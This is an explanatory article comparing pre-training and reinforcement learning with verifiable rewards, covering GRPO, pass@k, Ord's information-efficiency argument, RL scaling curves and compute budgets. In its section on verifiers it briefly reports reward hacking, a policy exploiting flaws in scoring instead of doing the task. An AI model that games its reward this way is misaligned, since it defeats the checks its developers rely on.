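# Pre-training and reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks: how the two stages trade off and where the split should sit

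## What are the two stages, and why do they come in this order?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible continuation. Developers train these models in two main stages. In pre-training, the model first learns to predict an enormous quantity of existing text, mostly web pages, books and computer code. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a program marks the attempts, and each update makes the successful ones more likely to recur. Pre-training can use almost any text, but RL of this kind needs tasks with answers that a program can check, so it has developed mainly in mathematics and programming.

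The two stages compete for the same chips. Researchers measure the compute each stage uses in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications of two numbers, because the unit applies equally to reading and writing text. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small chess-playing language models through the whole sequence and measured every stage in FLOPs, with pre-training budgets from 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 6.5 × 10¹⁹.

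### Pre-training: predicting the next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, in the sentence "Seven boxes of eight eggs hold 56 eggs," the model reads as far as "hold" and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm then changes the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to make the actual next token, "56", slightly more probable in that place. The same happens at every other position in the sentence. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next.

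The quantity that training drives down is the pre-training loss, the average negative log-probability of the true next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the tokens of the text and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. If the model gave "56" a probability of 0.5, that position would add 0.69 to the sum; at 0.01 it would add 4.6. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper behind OpenAI's first GPT model, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues maximised the sum of log-probabilities, which is equivalent because only the sign differs.

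Researchers often report perplexity, $e^L$, instead of the loss $L$. The first GPT model reached a perplexity of 18.4 on its corpus of unpublished books, so its loss was ln 18.4, or about 2.91. Loosely, the model was as uncertain at each step as someone choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Both numbers depend on the text and how the tokenizer splits it, so comparing two models is meaningful only when the text and tokenization are the same.

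A model with a low loss can do more than predict text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could translate, answer trivia questions and do three-digit arithmetic after seeing an instruction and a few worked examples in its input, with no further change to its parameters. They also pointed out that the loss falls smoothly as models grow and correlates well with performance on many other tasks, which is why developers watch it closely. But the loss still measures imitation, so if the egg sentence had contained "54" instead, training would have pushed the model towards 54.

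### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The RL stage rewards the model for correct answers instead of training it to predict what an author wrote. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. Earlier RL on language models mostly took its rewards from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. *Tülu 3* replaced the reward model with a simple function that gives a fixed reward for a correct output and nothing otherwise. Any procedure that decides the reward this way is called a verifier. For school arithmetic, the verifier in *Tülu 3* extracts the last number in the output and compares it with the known answer.

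Suppose the problem is: "A baker fills 12 trays with 6 rolls each and has 5 rolls left over. How many rolls did she bake?" The answer is 77.

1. The model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, each with its own reasoning. They differ because the model is a probability distribution over outputs (RL researchers call it the policy) and each rollout is a fresh draw. Say that of eight rollouts two end in 77, five in 72 because they leave out the spare rolls, and one in 23.
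2. The verifier gives the two that end in 77 a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. It looks at nothing but the final number, so a muddled argument that happens to arrive at 77 earns full marks.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average of the group, here 0.25.
4. It then changes the parameters so that the two rollouts above the average become more probable and the six below it less so.

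The most widely copied recipe for steps 3 and 4 is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. It gives rollout $i$, in a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the baker's case, the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, even tokens that did not affect the result.

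When rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, the formula gives a correct rollout $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A single success among 16 rollouts gets +3.87, while a success on a problem the model nearly always solves gets close to 0. When all the rollouts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, which is one reason to add a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does.

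The full objective has two brakes on it. In the form that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses, training maximises the average over many questions of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the rollout's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping the ratio removes the incentive to move the policy very far based on one batch. The second term penalises the policy $\pi_\theta$ for drifting from a reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* sets $\beta$ to only 0.001, and *AgentMath* drops the penalty to allow more exploration.

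RLVR and GRPO often appear together, but the source of the reward (RLVR) and the method for turning rewards into an update (GRPO) are separate choices. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO on scores from a learned reward model. *Tülu 3* ran RLVR with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a half-finished rollout will do. GRPO uses the group average instead of that network, and the original argument for it was that this saves memory and computation.

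For programming tasks, the verifier compiles the code and runs it against test cases. The DeepSeek team did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it found them prone to reward hacking, in which the policy earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

### Counting successes: pass@k

A model that samples its answers has no single score on a problem, only a rate of success. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, worked out how to estimate it without wasting samples. Draw $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

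$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of k-sized subsets that contain no correct answer. With 50 correct answers out of 200, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95.

The gap between small and large k can be wide. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. So it could already write correct programs for many problems on which it usually failed. A gap this large gives RL room to improve the model, because training can raise the frequency of a correct rollout that turns up once in fifty tries.

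### What comes between the two stages

Developers seldom go straight from pre-training to RL. Mid-training first continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected mix of text rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example answers to chosen prompts. Both steps use the loss formula given above and change only the text, so all training before RL is imitation.

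*DeepSeekMath* contains an early case of mid-training, before the name was common. Its experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model show how much the choice of text can matter. The starting model solved 2.9% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Training on another 400 billion tokens of general text left the score at 2.9%, and 150 billion tokens of mathematical text then raised it to 19.1%. When the 400 billion tokens were code instead, the same mathematical training raised the score to 21.9%.

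The role of SFT is more contested. It teaches the format of an answer and gives RL a better starting point, but *DeepSeek-R1* argues that it can also limit a model's reasoning, because human-written solutions tend to leave out helpful steps such as checking and backtracking. To test this, the DeepSeek team trained one model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model (the model after pre-training). R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. The released model, R1, therefore began with SFT on a few thousand examples and then alternated between RL and SFT. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, it scored 59.0% after the first SFT, 74.0% after RL, 78.1% after more SFT and 79.8% after a final round of RL. R1-Zero had reached 77.9% without any SFT. SFT and the final, broader round of RL mostly improved other skills, such as following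 precise instructions, where R1 scored 83.3% on one test and R1-Zero scored 46.6%.

### Imitation first: how the recipe arose

Training by imitation and then RL predates today's language models. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program and the first to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. They trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. They then had it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The resulting network beat the imitator in more than 80% of games. But the imitator was the better source of candidate moves when AlphaGo searched ahead. Silver, Huang and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a variety of promising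 moves, while RL settles on the single best one. A similar difference appears in language models between pass@1 and pass@k.

DeepMind soon removed the imitation. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone and beat the earlier program 100–0. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to other games with AlphaZero, which started from random parameters and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training.

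RL can start from scratch in a board game because even random play produces a result that the rules can score, and a beginner that plays against itself wins some of its games. A random language model produces gibberish, and as Shen and colleagues note, the space of possible outputs is so large that the model would hardly ever earn a reward. Pre-training gives RL a model that earns rewards often enough to learn from them. The DeepSeek team likewise attributes its own result to pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a good deal of mathematics and code, which enabled the base model to propose plausible solutions for RL to select from. The team adds that some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero had been exposed to worked reasoning even though it had no SFT.

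For several years RL was the smaller of the two stages. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the standard post-training recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which used SFT, then a reward model, then RL, largely to make models follow instructions. In *Tülu 3* (November 2024), RLVR was still a finishing step. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on school arithmetic from 84.3% to 87.6%, and its average over all benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.8.

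By then, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) had already reported results at a larger scale. It presented o1, a model trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. o1 averaged 74% on the AIME, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o, and its accuracy kept rising as OpenAI put more compute into RL. OpenAI did not disclose the base model or the amount of compute, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) gave clearer evidence of that effect, because R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same exam with RL as the only addition. Its training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of more than five million rollouts.

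Training recipes have since become more elaborate. Lambert describes a 2026 pattern in which developers train many specialist models and then merge their skills into one. Pre-training still comes first, but much more of the compute now goes to post-training, which is mostly RL. One estimate Lambert cites puts post-training at more than half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute by the end of 2026.

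Shen and colleagues conclude that the useful question is now how good a pre-trained model has to be before RL starts, rather than whether RL should start from one at all. This is a question about how to divide a compute budget, because every FLOP used to improve the pre-trained model is one that RL cannot use. A second question is whether RL could learn from some of the pre-training text. In pre-training, the model still learns from trillions of tokens by imitation alone. If RL could use some of that text too, the boundary between the stages would move, but most of it comes with no answer for a verifier to check.

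## How efficiently does each stage turn compute into ability?

Pre-training and RL share one compute budget, so it matters how much ability each adds per FLOP. Researchers have tried to measure this in two ways. The first is to count the information in the training signal, and by that count RL is thousands to millions of times less efficient than pre-training. The second is to train models with increasing amounts of RL and plot how much they improve. RL looks much better on those plots, though each further gain takes more compute than the last.

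### Counting bits

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, set out the information argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from one token of text at the start of pre-training. This maximum falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is. Ord puts it at about 3 bits late in pre-training, when the model can predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text.

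Those 3 bits are the pre-training loss in another unit. The loss uses natural logarithms, so dividing it by ln 2 (0.693) converts it to bits. The first GPT model's loss of 2.91 equals 4.2 bits per token, and 3 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 8.

Ord checks the figure against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training text. At about 30 bits per parameter, the model has room for about 3 bits per token. Ord was surprised that the numbers were so close, and guesses that the waste in learning and the waste in storage happen to cancel. The match shows only that the parameters could hold that much information.

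RL supplies far less information, because a verifier that only passes or fails a rollout gives the model at most 1 bit, however long the rollout is. Late in pre-training, 10,000 tokens of text supply about 30,000 bits, while a 10,000-token rollout supplies at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. Ord chose this length because DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. For software jobs that would take a person an hour or more, he guesses that a rollout runs to a million tokens, which would widen the gap to about three million to one.

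Even 1 bit is optimistic, because a verdict carries that much only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, the average information in a verdict is the binary entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When a model succeeds on 1% of rollouts, each success provides log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, of information. Each failure provides only 0.0145 bits because it was nearly certain in advance. The average is 0.08 bits per rollout.

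| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per token, 10,000-token rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.00005 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The formula is symmetric, so a task that the model solves 99% of the time also yields 0.08 bits. Ord points out that this could be a problem for developers who want to push reliability above 99%. At a 1% success rate, GRPO loses some of the little information available, because a group of 16 rollouts contains no success 85% of the time and the model learns nothing from such a group.

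The verdicts on the 5.3 million rollouts used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 44 trillion bits at Ord's rate. Yet training on those verdicts raised R1-Zero's AIME score fivefold.

### Why a few bits can go a long way

Ord's figures are upper limits on how much a model can learn, and it may learn much less. Some of the 3 bits per token are chance, such as the name a stranger gave to a dog, and training cannot make them predictable. Ord also notes that bits differ in value. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little, whereas the outcome of an attempt is nearly always relevant to the task.

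*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this point to explain why RL works. Its author had accepted Ord's reasoning but could not reconcile it with RL runs that produce strong gains in as few as ten updates. The paper proposes that most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task and so acts as noise for that task, while the one-bit verdict on a rollout is entirely about the task.

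The main evidence in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* is a comparison of RL with SFT on the model's own successful rollouts. SFT trains the model to imitate those rollouts token by token. According to the essay, SFT does worse than RL, even though it gives a loss at every token, as pre-training does, and so should win easily on a simple count of bits. The essay gives no figures for this, and the comparison proves less than it seems to. Because the model wrote those tokens itself, the only new information in them is which rollouts passed, which RL also uses.

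The other half of the explanation is more convincing. Ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024, so if a good method is already among the thousand things a model might try, a small number of verdicts can in principle single it out. Learning English from scratch would take far more. On this account, RL can change a model only a little, though very precisely, and mid-training helps by starting the model closer to the desired behavior.

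Graded rewards could also provide more information than a pass or a fail. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory provide up to 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Even if it extracted all 32, a 10,000-token rollout would provide only 0.0032 bits per token, about a thousandth of the figure for pre-training.

### Depth at the expense of breadth

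Ord still thinks such a large gap must have practical effects. He conjectures that RL makes a model very good at the tasks it trains on and does little for anything else. He points to DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems, where RL on one Atari game usually impeded learning another, and an agent that was superhuman at Go could not play tic-tac-toe. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody planned for, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, so a better score on one test used to be a sign of improvement in many untested areas. If Ord is right, a benchmark gain from RL is weaker evidence of such broad improvement.

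Experiments partly support this. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran RL on mathematics problems alone. Their models improved on other mathematics tests but barely changed on programming and science questions, and some of the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. The pattern varies, however. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

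It is also unclear whether a shortage of bits is the cause. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that pre-training does not generalise far either, and only appears to because ordinary text contains such a variety of tasks. If so, RL on enough different tasks would broaden a model too. Ord's argument would then be about how much compute RL needs, since every new kind of task requires its own long rollouts. Experiments that train only on mathematics cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

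### How returns to RL flatten

Information counts cannot show how fast a model actually improves. To measure that, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of running time on one chip) on RL experiments. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held back 1,000 of these, and after every 100 training steps had the model attempt each one 16 times. The average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

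$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours of RL and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. The other two parameters describe efficiency. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

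| Run | Ceiling $A$ | Steepness $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer rollouts (32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048 rollouts) | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

The run with larger batches was the longest, at 100,000 GPU-hours, and its returns shrank as compute grew. Its fitted curve puts half of the maximum possible gain in the first 10,909 GPU-hours. Doubling the compute added another 26% of that maximum, the next doubling added 15%, and the one after that added 6%. By the end, the model had made about 98% of the maximum gain.

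A change to the recipe can therefore raise the ceiling or reduce the compute needed to approach it, and the difference matters when choosing a method from small trials. Raising the length limit on rollouts from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens lifted the ceiling, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway there, so the longer rollouts would have looked worse in a short trial. Khatri and colleagues advise developers to raise the ceiling first and improve efficiency afterwards. Some of the changes that raised it were simple, such as computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision. In an early version of the recipe, this moved the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, although it made little difference to the finished recipe on that model.

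Pre-training researchers usually fit a power law, $R_C = A - D/C^B$, where $D$ is a constant. The sigmoid reduces to this formula when $C$ is much larger than $C_{\text{mid}}$, but it fits the earlier part of a run better. Khatri and colleagues fitted both to the first half of the 100,000-hour run. The power law predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. The sigmoid predicted 0.645, and the run leveled off at around 0.65.

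The ceiling of 0.645 applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems, not to RL in general. A ceiling can also be hard to predict from the early part of a run. Cheng and colleagues fitted a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the two fits were almost indistinguishable. They then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while a run on mathematics and code bent towards a plateau. Predictions were good for mathematics tests and less good for coding and planning. Steady gains with the logarithm of RL compute, such as those Meta reported for its Muse Spark model, therefore don't show whether the ceiling is far away or just beyond the compute tested.

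### Larger models gain more from the same RL compute

Tan and colleagues varied the size of the model. They ran RL on the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure $L$ is the fraction of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. (They call it the test loss, but it is unrelated to the pre-training loss.) For a model with $N$ parameters, it follows

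$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

$E(N)$ sets the starting level, and the learning efficiency $k(N)$ determines how fast failures fall as compute grows. Efficiency rises with model size but levels off at $K_{\max}$, and a model with $N_0$ parameters has half the maximum efficiency. For the base models, one fit gives $K_{\max}$ = 0.135 and $N_0$ = 13.1 billion. The efficiencies and the drop in failures given below follow from these two values.

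| Parameters | Efficiency $k$ | Drop in failures per tenfold compute | Pass rate after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | 6% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 29% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 51% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 56% |

At these rates, the 72-billion-parameter model would need about 430 times as much RL compute to halve its failures, and the 7-billion-parameter model about 2.5 million times as much. Even an infinitely large model would cut its failures by only 27% for each tenfold increase in RL compute. When compute was limited, though, the 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed the 72-billion one for the same compute, because it used less compute per step and so completed more training steps.

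The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, but with a lower maximum efficiency, 0.089 against 0.128 for comparable Qwen models. The return on RL compute thus depends heavily on the starting model, which is why Shen and colleagues fit a joint law to both stages. Tan and colleagues also found that, with the total amount of training held fixed, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, while 100 repetitions led to overfitting.

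These numbers have limits. Rollouts were capped at 4,096 tokens, well short of what reasoning models now write. The FLOP count covers the updates but not the generation of rollouts, which would add roughly a third. The formula also has no floor on failures, so it predicts that they fall to zero with enough compute. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues offer an S-shaped alternative that does have a floor, and it fits the same data well.

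### Ord's exchange rate

Neither set of experiments compares RL with other uses of compute. Ord attempted this comparison in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), using charts that OpenAI released with its reasoning models. He mainly compares RL with inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer a question. A developer can increase inference compute by letting the model reason for longer.

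When OpenAI launched o1, it showed two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME. One plotted accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute, both on logarithmic axes that spanned a factor of about 100. Ord's estimate follows from the slopes:

1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each factor of ten.
2. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each factor of ten.
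3. The RL slope is therefore roughly half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many factors of ten to produce the same gain. To go from 20% to 80% takes four of them, which is 10,000 times the compute.

The rounding in the last step matters. At exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 60-point gain takes about 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute.

Ord looked for the same pattern in later models. OpenAI's chart for o3, the successor to o1, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases 10,000-fold, which is nearly the same slope. o3 used about ten times as much RL as o1 and reached the same scores with a third of the tokens, as the estimate predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, but OpenAI has not said how much RL went into GPT-5, so that result supports the estimate only if the increase was again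 tenfold.

To compare RL with pre-training, Ord uses two earlier estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute gives about the same benefit as a 100-fold increase in training compute. Converting inference compute to RL compute again doubles the number of factors of ten, so he concludes that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute. This is the least certain part of his argument because it combines two rough conversion rates.

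Ord adds that such poor scaling fits his information argument, but it fits only loosely. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than pre-training, its curve on a logarithmic axis would shift to the right without changing slope. A shallower slope requires the disadvantage to grow during training, which could happen if rollouts get longer. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute gives only 10 times the steps. That would halve the slope, but in Ord's comparison RL's slope is a third of pre-training's.

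### The price of the next tenfold increase

RL was nevertheless a bargain at first, because developers were using so little of it. Let pre-training cost 1 unit of compute and RL cost $r$ units. Increasing RL tenfold multiplies the total training cost by

$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Total before | Total after a tenfold increase | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
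| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. With about 9% more training compute, OpenAI would have got a model that needs a third as many tokens for the same result. This is an excellent trade, because a developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. When RL and pre-training use equal compute, the same tenfold increase in RL takes 9 units instead of 0.09, a hundred times as much compute for the same improvement.

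A chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that one developer had already reached that point. Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had grown about a millionfold across the industry while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. He expected one or two more cheap jumps, after which developers would have to rely on longer and more expensive reasoning. His forecast assumed that pre-training had stalled, but loss figures published in 2026 have made that assumption out of date.

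### Epoch AI's reply

The research institute Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, which agrees that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. But it argues that some tasks are out of reach however long the model reasons, and that further RL can make them solvable, so no exchange rate between RL and inference applies to those tasks.

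Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure itself, because Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers. Ord can partly answer this, since a later version of the o1 chart marks relative compute and confirms the hundredfold span. But the estimate is very sensitive to the slopes. If the RL slope were 60% of the inference slope instead of half, the factor would fall from 10,000 to about 2,200, and at 40% it would rise to 100,000.

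The slope also depends on the algorithm. Epoch AI notes that the recipe from Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as fast as standard GRPO. Doubling the slope on Ord's chart would make RL and inference equally efficient, so that 100 times more of either would have the same effect. The comparison is only suggestive, since Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI, and their GRPO run became unstable partway through. But Epoch AI makes a reasonable case that RL can do better than it did in o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a tiny part of the training cost, and developers have probably found better algorithms and more varied tasks since.

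The cost of using a model at a given level of ability also falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost generally falls by a factor of five to ten per year, but cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

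With a better algorithm, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds more ability, but once RL costs as much as pre-training, that increase still multiplies the total training cost by 5.5.

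## How much pre-training does reinforcement learning need before it works?

During RL, a model learns nothing from a problem if every rollout fails, so the base model has to succeed at least occasionally before RL can improve it. School arithmetic can require surprisingly little pre-training, but the amount needed rises steeply with the number of steps in a solution.

### Why long tasks defeat a weak model

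Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right with probability $P$, independently of the others. A verifier that checks only the final answer rewards each rollout with probability $P^T$, so the model needs $1/P^T$ rollouts on average for each success.

| Success rate per step | Rollouts per success, 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
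| 50% | 1,024 | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |
| 90% | 2.9 | 194 | 38,000 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

On a ten-step task, a model with a probability $P$ = 0.5 of getting each step right needs about 1,000 rollouts per success, and a model with $P$ = 0.9 needs about 3. With GRPO and groups of 16, the weaker model would fail every rollout in 98% of its groups, and the stronger one in 0.1%. Pre-training is a good way to raise $P$ because it trains every step separately, including steps the model would never have reached by itself.

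*What Broke & Why* (2026) applied RL to a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in software projects. After several fixes the run was stable, but at step 146 only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the average reward was no higher than at step 16. Stabilizing the run did not raise the reward because the model produced too few successes to learn from.

The formula is, if anything, too optimistic, since it assumes that a model is as reliable on the fifth step as on the first. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested this by chaining school arithmetic problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem. Using a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and equal compute, they compared RL on only the longest chains with RL on chains that gradually grew from one problem to five.

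| Problems in chain | Predicted by $P^T$ | Before RL | After RL on five-problem chains only | After RL on gradually longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% | 1.5% | 9.8% |

Before RL, the model solved five-problem chains less than a tenth as often as the formula predicts. Motwani and colleagues attribute the shortfall to skills that only long tasks exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate results. RL on the longest chains alone made the model worse at them, while gradually lengthening the chains nearly tripled its score. After each stage, the model could solve chains of the next length often enough for RL to work. For example, training on chains of up to three problems raised the score on four-problem chains from 6.7%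 to 15.6%. In their simplified mathematical model, the batch size needed grows exponentially with task length under direct training, but only in proportion to it under gradual training.

Easier problems can help even when the model starts with no successes. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that their base model never solved. Methods that give more frequent rewards, encourage varied attempts or assign credit more finely all failed, but adding easier examples to the training set worked without any change to the RL algorithm. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) shortens the task by giving the model part of a correct solution to finish. Its models learned to solve problems that neither SFT nor ordinary RL had solved.

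These methods reduce how much pre-training a hard task requires, but the model still has to succeed at the easiest version of the task. Someone also has to supply the easier problems or the worked solutions.

### Coverage

Few real tasks divide into equal, independent steps. Theorists therefore work with coverage, which is how much probability the base model gives to good answers, however many steps they take. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient:

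$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model. The policy $\pi^*$ maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model. If $\pi^*$ gives a correct proof a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it 0.0005, the coefficient is at least 1,000. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one would have to draw from the base model to get a good one by chance, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

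Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of responses that the verifier must mark from the number that the model must generate. Careful exploration can keep the number marked low even when coverage is poor, but it can't do the same for the number generated. They prove that any algorithm of the kind they consider must generate a number of responses at least proportional to the coverage coefficient, up to a cap that depends on the drift penalty. The only exception is an algorithm that has the verifier mark at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible for text.

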